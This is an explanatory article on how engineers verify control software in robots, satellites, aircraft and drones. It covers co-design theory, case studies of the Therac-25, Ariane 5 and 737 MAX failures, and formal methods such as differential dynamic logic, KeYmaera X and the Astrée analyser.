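# Hardware-software co-design and the verifiability of AI in physical machines

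## Control loops, embedded computers and what verification means

Software moves robots, aircraft and precision machines. Engineers call the mechanism it moves, such as an arm, a vehicle or a positioning stage, the plant. The computer inside the machine that controls the plant is called an embedded computer. The same program can move two machines differently because its effect depends on the processor, the sensors and the plant. Some teams therefore practise co-design, choosing hardware and software together so that each relies on properties of the other.

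In many newer machines, part of the control software is learned. The learned part is usually a neural network, a large formula whose numbers come from training on data instead of from a programmer. Anyone who wants to use such a machine near people first has to show that it will behave as it should. They can prove properties of equations, analyse the program or test the finished machine. Each method covers a different part of the system, and a machine with a correct proof can still fail in a part that none of them covers.

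### Once round the loop

In the elbow of a robot arm, an encoder (a sensor on a rotating shaft) converts the shaft's angle into a number. A computer compares that number with the joint's target angle and calculates the torque, or twisting force, needed to correct the difference. The actuator, here an electric motor with its power electronics (the drive), turns the torque command into current and the current into torque. The forearm moves, the encoder takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. The encoder's position matters because, as *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out, an encoder on the motor's side of the gearbox misses any bending or play in the gears.

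The rule that turns angles into torque is the control law. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AthenaZero*, describe a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs, and its joints follow a very common law. For one joint it reads

τ = F + K(r − q) + D(s − v)

where τ is the torque, q and v are the measured angle and speed, and r and s are the desired ones. The number K acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and D acts like a damper that resists speed errors. F is a torque that the computer works out in advance from a model of the arm, for example to hold up the forearm's weight.

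In practice, several loops run one inside another. AthenaZero's main computer sends new targets 1,000 times a second (1 kHz), while the drives evaluate the law above at 4 kHz and regulate the motor current at 16 kHz. A message from the computer to the drives and back takes about 650 of the 1,000 microseconds between targets.

Control rates vary between machines. The drives of the construction robot in *Tripody* (2026) regulate speed at 5 kHz and current at 15 kHz, and *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing* (2019), on space robots, gives 20 to 100 kHz as typical for motor control. The small industrial arm in *Communicative Efficiency of Single vs. Multi-Axis Robot Neck Motion* (2026) is much slower, with a control loop of 125 Hz, or one update every 8 milliseconds. A rate of 1 kHz is common for arms that work near people. One reason, according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2*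 (2026), is that a torque loop this fast lets the software above it treat each joint as an ideal source of torque. This makes programming easier, but any proof about that software will rest on the assumption that the joints behave this way.

### Embedded computers and deadlines

An embedded computer may be far weaker than a phone. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in orbit on the small satellite InnoCube, whose pointing is controlled by a computer that runs at 40 MHz with 256 kilobytes of memory. That is enough because the satellite turns slowly and its control loop runs only once a second.

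Embedded computers differ from other computers in that their results must arrive by a deadline, after which they are no longer useful. If a correct torque command reaches a robot arm late, the arm has already left the position the torque was calculated for. Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* specifies that when customers control its arms from their own computer, the network round trip, the customer's computation and the robot's own processing must together take less than 1 millisecond. If they take longer, the robot drops the late command and applies the previous torques again. After 20 dropped commands in a row, it stops. If the customer's computer stalls, the arm therefore runs on old torques for about 20 milliseconds before the robot stops.

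To show that a program meets its deadline, engineers add its longest possible computation time, its longest wait for other programs and the largest variation in its starting time, then check that the sum is below the deadline. Measurement alone cannot establish these maximums because, as *Physical AI* notes, the longest delay observed in a finite number of runs may not be the longest possible.

### Where learned components sit

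Neural networks are now used at four places in the control loop. The most familiar is perception, where a network turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene. For example, depth cameras often return wrong distances for clear glass, or none at all, so a system called ClearGrasp infers the shape of transparent objects. The inferred shape still needs checking wherever a bad grasp could break something.

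A network can also estimate a quantity that no sensor measures. Helicopters have no onboard scale, so crews add up the empty weight, fuel, people and cargo, and keep the total deliberately pessimistic. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. Its computing time was limited to 1 millisecond.

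In direct control, the network replaces the control law. InnoCube normally turns using a spring-and-damper law much like the elbow's. In the LeLaR experiment, a network instead commanded the torques of the satellite's three reaction wheels (flywheels that turn the satellite as they speed up or slow down). Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, and it became the first learned attitude controller to work in orbit. A separate program, the "safety cage", compared the satellite's measurements with fixed limits and would switch the network off if the measurements went outside them.

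In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared conventional and learned versions of eight control models, including a cruise control and a rocket landing system. On average, the learned versions had 25.7% more functional blocks in their diagrams and 20.5% more connections. Block counts are a crude measure, since one block may add two numbers and another may contain a whole network, but the increase suggests that the learned versions are harder to check.

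Finally, policies map observations to actions, and the largest of them handle a whole task. Such a policy may take camera images and an instruction in words and return the movements for plugging in a connector. These policies update more slowly than the control loops that drive the joints. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a learned policy issues new joint targets 50 times a second, and a spring-and-damper law turns them into torques at 1 kHz. The policy in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) updates 15 times a second, above a loop that also runs at 1 kHz. A policy's update rate can matter a good deal. The robot in *Wrench-ACT* (2026) inserted an industrial connector in 80% of attempts with 50 policy updates a second, and in 36% with 30. In *PhysEvo* (2026), a general-purpose model called Astra sets the targets for twelve arm joints directly, while a separate executor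 enforces the motors' limits.

How much a conventional proof establishes about a machine's behavior depends on where the learned component sits. Under a whole-task policy, the robot's elbow keeps its old control law, and what engineers have shown about that law remains true, but they can no longer use it to predict where the hand will go. On InnoCube, no old control law remained in the loop while the network was running the controls.

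### Verification, validation and certification

Verification, validation and certification have separate meanings, which everyday use tends to blur. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements. NASA describes it as proof of compliance with each "shall" statement in the specification, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation shows that the product does what its users need in the place where they will use it. In certification, an authority or a recognised body accepts that the evidence for a given product meets a standard or a law.

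Suppose the specification requires the elbow joint to come to rest within half a degree of its target in one second, with any load up to 3 kg in the hand. An engineer can verify this by calculation, or by hanging weights on the arm and measuring. Validation means watching the arm do its real job, such as passing tools to a mechanic, whose fingers may get in the way. The joint can meet the requirement and still bruise them, because the requirement doesn't limit force. For certification, the manufacturer gives the calculations and test records to an outside body, which decides whether they satisfy the standard for that kind of robot.

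In NASA's scheme, verification and certification happen once per design, however many units the factory builds. Each unit then goes through a smaller set of acceptance tests, which show that it conforms to the design. If a technician glues an encoder slightly crooked onto an elbow joint, the joint's design is still fully verified, and only an acceptance test would catch the mistake.

A learned component needs a different kind of requirement. Nobody can write down in advance which weight the helicopter network should return for a given set of measurements, so Valot and colleagues set statistical requirements instead. The average error on test data must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and with 99% probability the average error over the whole operating range must lie within a twentieth of the test figure. Engineers can verify these requirements, but a low average still allows much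 larger errors on individual takeoffs. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the crew uses the weight estimate.

Certification also seems uncommon among autonomous systems. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 24% of 41 respondents said their system had been certified. Some of them named an internal standard, so the share certified by an outside body is probably lower.

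### From a proved law to a moving machine

A short proof about the elbow shows how much can lie between a theorem and a machine. Let the target be fixed and let F cancel the forearm's weight exactly. With J for the forearm's inertia, J times the acceleration then equals K(r − q) − Dv. Define a kind of energy,

V = ½Jv² + ½K(r − q)²

which is the energy of the motion plus that of the imaginary spring. Differentiating V and putting in the equation of motion gives a rate of change of −Dv². This is never positive, so V never grows. If the elbow starts at rest 10 degrees from its target, it can therefore never be more than 10 degrees away, and it eventually settles on the target. The proof holds for every positive value of J, K and D.

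It is a proof about equations, though. Between them and a moving arm there are six layers, counting the equations themselves.

| Layer | On the elbow | How the proved result can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | The equations above, in exact numbers and continuous time | They leave out something relevant, such as the fact that the computer updates the torque in steps |
| Number format | Angles, speeds and gains, each with a limited number of bits | Rounding wipes out a small correction, or a sum exceeds the largest number available |
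| Compiled program | The machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code | The instructions compute something slightly different from the source code |
| Processor timing | The time from the encoder reading to the new torque | Another program occupies the memory and the torque comes late |
| Hardware condition | The state of this processor, encoder and motor today | A bit flips in memory, or a motor winding overheats |
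| Physical plant | The real forearm, with its motor, gears, cables and load | Friction, flexing gears or a motor weaker than its data sheet |

A delay in one layer can make the elbow unstable even when the proof contains no mistake. If the angle in the control law is out of date by a time Δ, the spring torque is calculated from the joint's earlier position. To a first approximation, this adds a torque of KΔv in the direction of motion, so the effective damping drops from D to D − KΔ. Morgan and colleagues reached a stiffness of 400 newton-metres per radian at AthenaZero's larger joints. At that stiffness, a delay of 1 millisecond removes 0.4 newton-metre-seconds per radian of damping, and a delay of 20 milliseconds removes 8. Once the loss exceeds D, V grows with every swing and the elbow oscillates.

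The plant can also depart from the proof's assumptions in milder ways. A drive uses the motor's torque constant to convert a torque command into a current, and Morgan and colleagues routinely found the manufacturers' figures for this constant 15 to 20% too high. For one motor with its gearbox, they measured 0.099 newton-metres per ampere where the specification gave 0.115. Had they not corrected for the difference, that joint would have delivered only 86% of every commanded torque. The energy argument would still hold, because K and D would shrink but stay positive. However, F would no longer fully cancel the weight. With a load of 30 newton-metres and the stiffness above, about 4 newton-metres would be missing. The joint would be stable but would come to rest about 0.7 degrees below its target, which violates the half-degree requirement.

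Any proof, analysis or test of such a machine should be judged by which of these layers it covers. The energy argument covers only the mathematical model. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the real embedded computer against a simulated plant. It covers the number format, the program and the timing, but only for the runs tried, and it still represents the forearm with equations. A trial on the finished arm covers all six layers, but only for one specimen, on one day, with the loads and movements of that trial. Evidence also applies to only one configuration. *Physical AI* treats the network's weights, the controller settings, the firmware and the calibration as a single release, since a change to any of them can invalidate the conclusions of earlier tests.

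Even careful projects tend to have more evidence for the upper layers than for the lower ones. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies, including a robot for grasping space debris. The robot's developers had formal requirements, proofs, monitors that check the system while it runs, and results from deliberately injected faults, but assurance after implementation and the transfer from simulation to hardware were still unresolved.

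## How joint design of hardware and software changes what the evidence covers

The elbow with the weak motor came to rest 0.7 degrees too low because its program commanded 30 newton-metres to hold up the load and the motor supplied only about 26. A designer could fix this without changing the software. If a spring in the joint carries 25 of the 30 newton-metres, the motor has to supply only 5. The same percentage error then leaves it 0.7 newton-metres short, and the elbow sags by 0.1 degrees, which is within the half-degree requirement. But the evidence now depends on the spring. If the spring breaks, the elbow drops by more than 3 degrees while the program runs exactly as before.

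Co-design consists of choices like this one, each of which moves part of the burden of proof from one layer of the machine to another.

### What engineers design together

Designers choose which functions to build as circuits and which to write as programs. The elbow's control law can run on a processor that also does other work, or in a circuit that computes nothing else. The program is easier to correct later, but the circuit can take the same time on every cycle, so nobody has to work out its worst-case time.

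Sensors and processors also have to suit each other. A fast camera is wasted on a computer that can't keep up, and a faster computer usually needs more power and so a bigger battery. The shape of the body is part of the same design problem. Halving the forearm's inertia halves its kinetic energy at a given speed, so a software error that swings the arm into someone does less harm.

Research on these choices developed in separate fields. Carlone and Pinciroli (2019), in *Robot Co-design*, trace one line to embedded computing, where Chinook was an early and influential method for designing circuits and programs together. A later language, AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), lets engineers describe both and check properties of each, but a person still has to come up with the design. Another line used simulated evolution to design bodies, such as rigid parts connected by joints,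 together with the neural networks that moved them. Carlone and Pinciroli object that these methods scale poorly because they handle so much detail, and that they don't guarantee correctness.

### Censi's theory

*A Mathematical Theory of Co-Design* (Censi, 2015) proposes describing all such components in the same way, by the functionality they provide and the resources they require. A battery, for example, provides energy and requires mass and money. A motor provides torque and speed, and requires voltage, current, mass and money.

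The theory's main assumption is that the relation between functionality and resources is monotone, meaning that resources sufficient for one functionality also suffice for any functionality that is no more demanding. For each functionality f, the minimal resource bundles for a component form a Pareto front h(f), a set in which no bundle is at least as good as another on every count. Engineers connect two components by requiring that the resources one needs do not exceed the functionality the other provides.

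In this example, a drone weighs 1 kg without its battery and must fly for half an hour. The battery figures below are Censi's for lithium polymer cells. The motors' power grows with the square of the lift, as in Censi's drone example. The other numbers are invented.

| Component | Provides | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | E watt-hours | E/250 kg and E/2.5 dollars |
| Motors | Lift for a total mass of m kg | 100m² watts |
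| Computer A | 20 processed images per second | 10 watts and $300 |
| Computer B | 20 processed images per second | 30 watts and $100 |

The requirements run in a circle, because the battery has to lift itself. With b for the battery's mass and c for the computer's power,

b = ½ × [100(1 + b)² + c] / 250

Censi's method starts from the lowest possible value, b = 0, and repeatedly puts the result back into the right-hand side. With computer A this gives 0.22, 0.32, 0.37 and 0.39 kg, eventually settling at 0.43 kg. With computer B it settles at 0.53 kg. Computer B's extra 20 watts would need only 40 grams of battery by themselves, but the battery grows by almost 100 grams because the motors have to lift the added weight. The drone weighs 1.43 kg with computer A and 1.53 kg with computer B, while the battery and computer together cost about $343 with A and $153 with B. Neither design is both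 lighter and cheaper, so both are on the Pareto front.

With nickel-metal hydride cells, which store 100 watt-hours per kilogram, each round of the calculation requires a heavier battery than the last and the sequence never settles, which proves that no such drone is possible. Censi showed that any network of monotone components, including one with loops, is itself monotone, and that the same procedure either approaches the full set of minimal designs or shows that there are none. Both results also require a technical continuity condition.

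These proofs are valid, but they apply to the model. They also show why teams can't safely choose parts one at a time. When Censi compared eight battery technologies, the best choice for the whole drone differed in most cases from the best choice for a battery alone.

Carlone and Pinciroli dispute the assumption of monotonicity. A larger frame uses more material, but it doesn't make a drone fly faster, and adding robots to a team that carries a heavy object doesn't always help. They drop the assumption and search over combinations of catalogue parts. This means they can't use Censi's general procedure, and large problems can become intractable.

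### Safety has to be put in

This form of co-design finds the minimum resources needed for a given functionality, or the most functionality that given resources allow. It produces evidence of safety only if the model includes safety as a requirement.

Suppose the drone's catalogue also contains a computer C, which needs 5 watts, costs $50 and processes 5 images per second. With C, the drone weighs 1.40 kg and its battery and computer cost about $90, both lower than in either earlier design. At 10 metres per second, however, it travels 2 metres between images, while the earlier designs travel half a metre. If nobody has specified a minimum image rate, this design ranks best in the model even though it is the most likely of the three to hit a tree.

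Carlone and Pinciroli's model of a racing drone includes such a link. Their program chose motors, a frame, a computer, a camera and a battery to reach the highest top speed on a budget of $1,000. In 0.3 seconds it found a drone costing $700.84 with an estimated top speed of 35.5 metres per second, one of four feasible designs in the catalogue. One constraint required the camera's image rate to rise with the top speed, so that a point 5 metres away would move by at most 30 pixels between images. Another required the computer to be fast enough to process every image. Both constraints serve navigation, and the model has no term for collisions, although Carlone and Pinciroli mention that one could limit motor power for safety.

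In *CODEI*, Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) chose a self-driving car's body, sensors, detection software, route planner and computer together. They first ran the planner through 205 simulated driving scenarios and recorded which places around the car it needed information about. They counted a place as covered by a sensor and its software only if the rates of missed objects and false alarms there, estimated from real sensor data, stayed below set limits. They then searched for the cheapest, lightest or lowest-power set of sensors that covered every place the planner needed.

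Safety does constrain the design here, but only as far as those limits express it. A car that meets them may still miss an object, and the evidence holds only for the scenarios and sensor data used. When Milojevic and colleagues assumed that no other cars could approach from the left or from behind, the program found designs that needed fewer resources. Such an assumption about traffic determines which sensors the car is built without, and a later software update can't add them.

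Censi notes that a designer can also treat a low probability of collision as functionality and trade it against power and sensor accuracy. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (Huang and Zardini, 2026) extends the theory to compute the probability that a design meets its specifications. Earlier versions handled uncertainty with upper and lower bounds, which can't distinguish a design that is almost always safe from one that is cautious everywhere. The designer still has to supply the input probabilities, so the result is only as good as their knowledge of the parts and the surroundings.

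### When coupling helps and when it hurts

Well-chosen hardware can make software much easier to verify, and sometimes makes verifying it unnecessary. Suppose a motorized elbow could injure someone by bending beyond 120 degrees, and the designer fits a steel stop at that angle. To rule out this hazard, engineers have to show that the stop withstands the motor's greatest torque and the energy of the moving forearm, but they don't have to show anything about the program. This holds whether the program is a control law, a neural network or a policy that someone retrains every week, so such measures are especially useful with learned components. The drawback is that the elbow can never bend further, even when this would be safe.

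Coupling also means that an error or change in one part can invalidate evidence about the whole machine. If the drone's cells store 10% less energy than their data sheet specifies, the battery it needs grows by a third, from 0.43 to 0.57 kg, because a heavier battery takes more power to carry and that power requires still more battery. A design with minimal resources has no margin for this unless the designer specified one. Similarly, replacing computer A with computer B leaves the image rate unchanged but makes the drone 7% heavier, so earlier flight tests of its braking no longer apply.

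Whether a coupling helps therefore depends on what each side relies on and whether anyone has checked it. In three well-documented accidents, an assumption that linked hardware and software turned out to be false. Each accident had several causes, and *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) warns that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

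### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which kept the machine from operating in a dangerous state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, chose to leave some of these off the Therac-25 and rely more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

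The software let several tasks use the same memory without proper coordination, so its behaviour could depend on which task reached the memory first. AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have found this flaw because it considered only computer failures caused by hardware. It excluded programming errors on the grounds that simulator tests and field use had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

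After the accidents, investigators found related errors in the Therac-20's software, where the interlocks had prevented any injury. The unstated assumption was that software with a good safety record would stay safe without the interlocks, but that record was for the software and interlocks together. AECL also misdiagnosed the fault at first. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a small switch and changed it, but Leveson and Turner report that a machine with this modification then overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington.

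The Therac-20 is good evidence that a hardware barrier can make software errors harmless, provided the barrier is independent of the software. In a later review, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Leveson and Turner attribute most computer-related accidents to requirements that leave something out, rather than to coding errors like those in the Therac-25. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is a clear example. On 4 June 1996 it veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded.

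The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to the two units that measured its attitude and movement. Their software, reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, included a routine for aligning the units before launch. The routine kept running after lift-off, when Ariane 5 had no use for it, and converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a smaller range. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format, and the error made the unit shut down. The backup unit's hardware was also working, but it ran the same software and shut down too.

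Engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error, but protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the variable that caused the failure unprotected because they believed it could not grow too large. This hidden assumption was true of Ariane 4's trajectory.

Testing Ariane 5's inertial reference units against their specification could not reveal the problem, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of that specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. According to the inquiry board, a ground test that fed the real units simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem. Ten years of work on Ariane 4 could not replace that test, because it provided evidence only about a different rocket.

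### Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software compensated for a change in the airframe. The engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to push it up further, and the pilot's control column became lighter to pull. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

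The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, the pilots lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

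In its final report on the Lion Air crash (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee lists among the contributing factors the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. The hidden assumptions were that one sensor showed the aircraft's true angle and that the crew would quickly correct the problem if it didn't.

MCAS did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the program met its requirements would not have prevented either crash. The revised version compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The software therefore depends less on any one sensor and less on how a surprised crew reacts.

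### Writing the assumptions down

The Ariane board proposed that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of the limits within which it works. The board argued that if the units had carried one, someone would have noticed that the new trajectory was outside those limits.

*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) applies a similar idea to the chips and programs that run language models. It keeps the requirements separate from the model used for optimisation, so leaving a constraint out of the model doesn't remove the requirement. Each proof comes with a list of the conditions it depends on. For one matrix-multiplication program, the list includes 96 kilobytes of shared memory for each block of work. The proof covers matrices of any size on such a chip, but engineers must review it again if the memory changes.

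Listing the conditions each proof depends on saves work, because a proof can be reused if its conditions haven't changed. In a sequence of five linked proofs, this reuse made checking 2.5 times as fast, but only 1.25 times as fast for edits that an AI agent had actually made. Such a list is easy to write for a computing chip, because its designers know how much memory it has. A robot's list would also have to cover friction, wear and the people nearby, and nobody can be sure that it is complete.

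The lists matter most for machines that change after delivery. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (Swanbeck and Pryor, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue robot that detects when it is no longer fit for its task and works out a new combination of hardware, software and behaviour. Its solver accepts a combination if the parts' declared requirements are compatible. That combination may never have been tested, so an assumption missing from the declarations might not be discovered until a rescue.

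## Proving a conventional embedded controller safe

The energy proof for the elbow assumed that the torque changes continuously with the angle, but a real controller holds each command until the next cycle while the machine keeps moving. A hybrid system is a model that combines such stepwise decisions with continuous motion. For hand-written controllers, engineers can prove properties of hybrid systems and show that much of the result also holds for the machine code, so learned components should be judged against that standard.

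### An axis and its end stop

Suppose a positioning stage at position x slides along a rail at speed v towards a steel end stop at position m. At least once every T seconds, the computer chooses between accelerating at A and braking at b. The stage must never hit the stop. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) works through the same problem for a car approaching a stoplight.

Under braking, the stage needs a distance of v²/(2b) to come to rest. The computer can therefore still prevent a collision exactly when

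m − x ≥ v²/(2b)

If the computer accelerates instead, it may not get another chance to brake for T seconds. By then the stage has travelled vT + AT²/2 and moves at v + AT. Accelerating is safe only if the remaining distance covers both this travel and the braking that follows:

m − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives the usual form of the rule:

m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

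With speed v = 1 m/s, braking b = 5 m/s² and acceleration A = 2 m/s², braking alone takes 0.1 m. The rule requires about 0.101 m if the control cycle lasts 1 millisecond, and 0.174 m if it lasts 50 milliseconds. A controller on the slower computer is just as safe, but it has to start braking about 7 cm earlier.

The computer's speed is therefore part of the safety proof, and a wrong value of T invalidates the proof. Suppose the program uses the rule for T = 1 millisecond, but other software on the processor stretches one cycle to 50 milliseconds. The stage may then begin to accelerate with 0.101 m left. By the time the computer can brake, the stage is moving at 1.1 m/s and is less than 5 cm from the stop, which it hits at about 0.85 m/s.

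### Inductive invariants

The rule covers only one cycle, but the stage has to stay safe over any number of cycles. To prove that it does, engineers look for an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. If the invariant also rules out a collision, the stage stays safe however many cycles it runs.

The proof needs an invariant stronger than the requirement x ≤ m, because a stage moving at full speed 1 mm from the stop satisfies x ≤ m but violates it a moment later. The condition m − x ≥ v²/(2b) works, and is easiest to check as v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

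The inequality v² ≤ 2b(m − x) holds at the start if the stage is at rest anywhere before the stop. While the stage brakes, v² changes at a rate of 2v × (−b), and 2b(m − x) changes at a rate of −2bv. These rates are equal, so the inequality stays true, and showing this doesn't require solving the equations of motion. While the stage accelerates, the stopping-distance rule ensures that the inequality still holds after T seconds. It also holds if the cycle ends early, because a shorter acceleration requires less distance. Since v² is never negative, the inequality implies that m − x is never negative either, so the stage never passes the stop.

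The rule for accelerating and braking is a control envelope, which gives the set of actions proved safe in each state. The proof covers any program that stays inside the envelope, however it computes when to accelerate or brake. The program can even be a neural network, if someone shows that the network stays inside. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer do this for several networks in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

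### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for such arguments, precise enough for a computer to check them. In dL, the axis becomes a short program:

( ((?S; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*

S stands for the stopping-distance rule. The question mark is a test, so the acceleration a can take the value A only if S is true. The sign ∪ means the program may take either option, and braking has no test. The braces contain the motion, which continues while the speed isn't negative and the clock t hasn't passed T. The asterisk means everything can repeat any number of times.

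If "axis" stands for this program, and A ≥ 0 and b > 0, the safety theorem is

v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [axis] x ≤ m

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The theorem holds for infinitely many speeds, distances and cycle times, which no series of tests could cover. However, a controller that never lets the car move would also satisfy it. Platzer uses angle brackets, as in ⟨axis⟩, which mean "after at least one run", to state that the car can get past any given point if the stoplight is far enough away.

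A dL proof breaks the program into pieces. To prove a property of a choice between two commands, one proves it for each command. For a loop, one supplies an invariant and proves the same things as for the axis. This leaves a set of inequalities between real numbers. An algorithm can always decide these in principle, but its running time can grow too fast for it to be useful in practice.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes KeYmaera X, a program that checks dL proofs. A core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code checks every proof, so a mistake in the much larger parts that search for proofs can't produce a false theorem. This protection doesn't cover arithmetic, which KeYmaera X usually sends to Mathematica or another outside solver. Researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify controllers for ground robots and trains, and the aircraft collision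 avoidance system ACAS X. The proofs are long but quick to check. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), one proof that a car keeps clear of another has 25,689 steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in about 16 seconds.

Finding a proof has traditionally taken much longer, because an expert has to choose the invariants and the order of the steps. Language models are beginning to speed this up. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 propose proofs, run them in KeYmaera X, summarise what went wrong and try again. They tested it on five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and the coolant system of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 solved all five, each within eight runs and a budget of $24, while the existing automation solved none. The coolant proof had taken a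 human expert three days. When GPT-5 received the full list of its failed attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two of the problems.

People can trust a language model to write the proofs because the theorem prover KeYmaera X rejects invalid ones. But KeYmaera X doesn't check whether the theorem describes the right machine, so people still have to check the model of the machine and the safety requirement.

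Control engineers often express invariants as control barrier functions. Such a function is positive or zero in the states that count as safe, and some available command can always keep it from becoming negative. For the axis, one such function is m − x − v²/(2b). *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) derives the method from the existing rules of dL, so KeYmaera X could support it without enlarging its core.

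### Model checking and the limits of automation

A model checker needs no invariant from the user. It visits every state the system can reach and checks whether any is unsafe. This works well for digital circuits, which have finitely many states, but the axis has infinitely many positions and speeds.

Some infinite systems can be reduced to finite ones. Suppose a drive must switch off if no command arrives within 3 milliseconds. Its model needs only a clock, and engineers call such a model a timed automaton. If the system compares its clocks only with whole numbers, readings of 1.2 and 1.7 milliseconds lead to the same decisions, provided that the clocks reach their next whole numbers in the same order in both cases. The model checker can then treat each group of equivalent readings as one state, which leaves a finite number of states to check.

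This stops working if a timed automaton also has a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an automaton reaches a given state. These automata can imitate any computer program, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

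Henzinger and colleagues also found a larger class of systems for which an algorithm does exist. In these systems, each quantity changes at a rate between two limits, such as a water level that rises by 1 to 3 cm per second. But whenever those limits change, the quantity must jump to a new value that doesn't depend on the old one. Few machines behave like this. The water level in a tank doesn't jump when someone opens the drain, and the position of a stage doesn't jump when the brake comes on.

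According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), setting a time limit makes reachability decidable without the jumps if no quantity ever decreases, but not if quantities can both rise and fall, as the water level in a tank can.

These results rule out a method that answers every question about every hybrid system. Individual systems can still have short proofs, as the axis does. In practice, engineers either supply an invariant or have a program compute a region that is certain to contain the reachable set, usually for a limited time. If this region contains no bad state, the system is safe for that time. If it contains one, the system may still be safe, because the region also includes states the system cannot reach. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes how to turn the results of these computations into proofs that KeYmaera X can check. One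 of its examples has seven variables and covers 20 units of time, whereas the theorem about the axis has no time limit.

### From the theorem to the C program

The theorem is about a rule, but the machine runs a program, typically written in C. Suppose the programmer stores A and b as the integers 2 and 5 and writes A/b. Integer division in C drops the remainder, so the result is 0 instead of 0.4. With a cycle of 50 milliseconds, the program lets the stage accelerate as close as 0.153 m from the stop instead of 0.174 m, and the stage can hit the stop at 0.46 m/s. Only some of the methods engineers use to check C code would catch this error.

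Static analysis examines a program without running it. The analyser Astrée works with ranges of values instead of single ones. If the distance lies between 0 and 2 m and the speed between 0 and 1 m/s, it calculates a range for every later result and checks whether any operation could overflow, divide by zero or read outside an array. The ranges may be wider than necessary but never too narrow, so Astrée is sound, meaning that if it reports no possible error of these kinds, the program has none.

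The drawback is false alarms. A program might set a flag when X is zero and divide by X only when the flag isn't set. An analyser that records only that X lies between 0 and 100 will report a possible division by zero. Astrée avoids this alarm by tracking the connection between the flag and X. No tool can avoid all false alarms, however. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that because correctness is undecidable, every sound tool must sometimes rely on human help, refuse some programs or reject correct ones.

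Even one false alarm per hundred operations would leave engineers with 1,000 to investigate in a program of 100,000 operations. Souyris and Delmas of Airbus write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the number has to come down to zero. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to prove the Airbus A340's 132,000 lines of primary flight control code free of run-time errors, with no false alarms. Monniaux and Miné (2014) report in *Verification of Control System Software* that the analysis took 14 hours for the A380, also without a false alarm. Astrée can avoid false alarms partly because it specialises in control programs, which don't use features such as dynamic memory allocation.

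Astrée is designed to detect errors like the overflow that destroyed Ariane 5, but its analysis depends on the input ranges that engineers give it. A sound analyser given Ariane 4's range of horizontal speeds would have passed the conversion that overflowed as safe.

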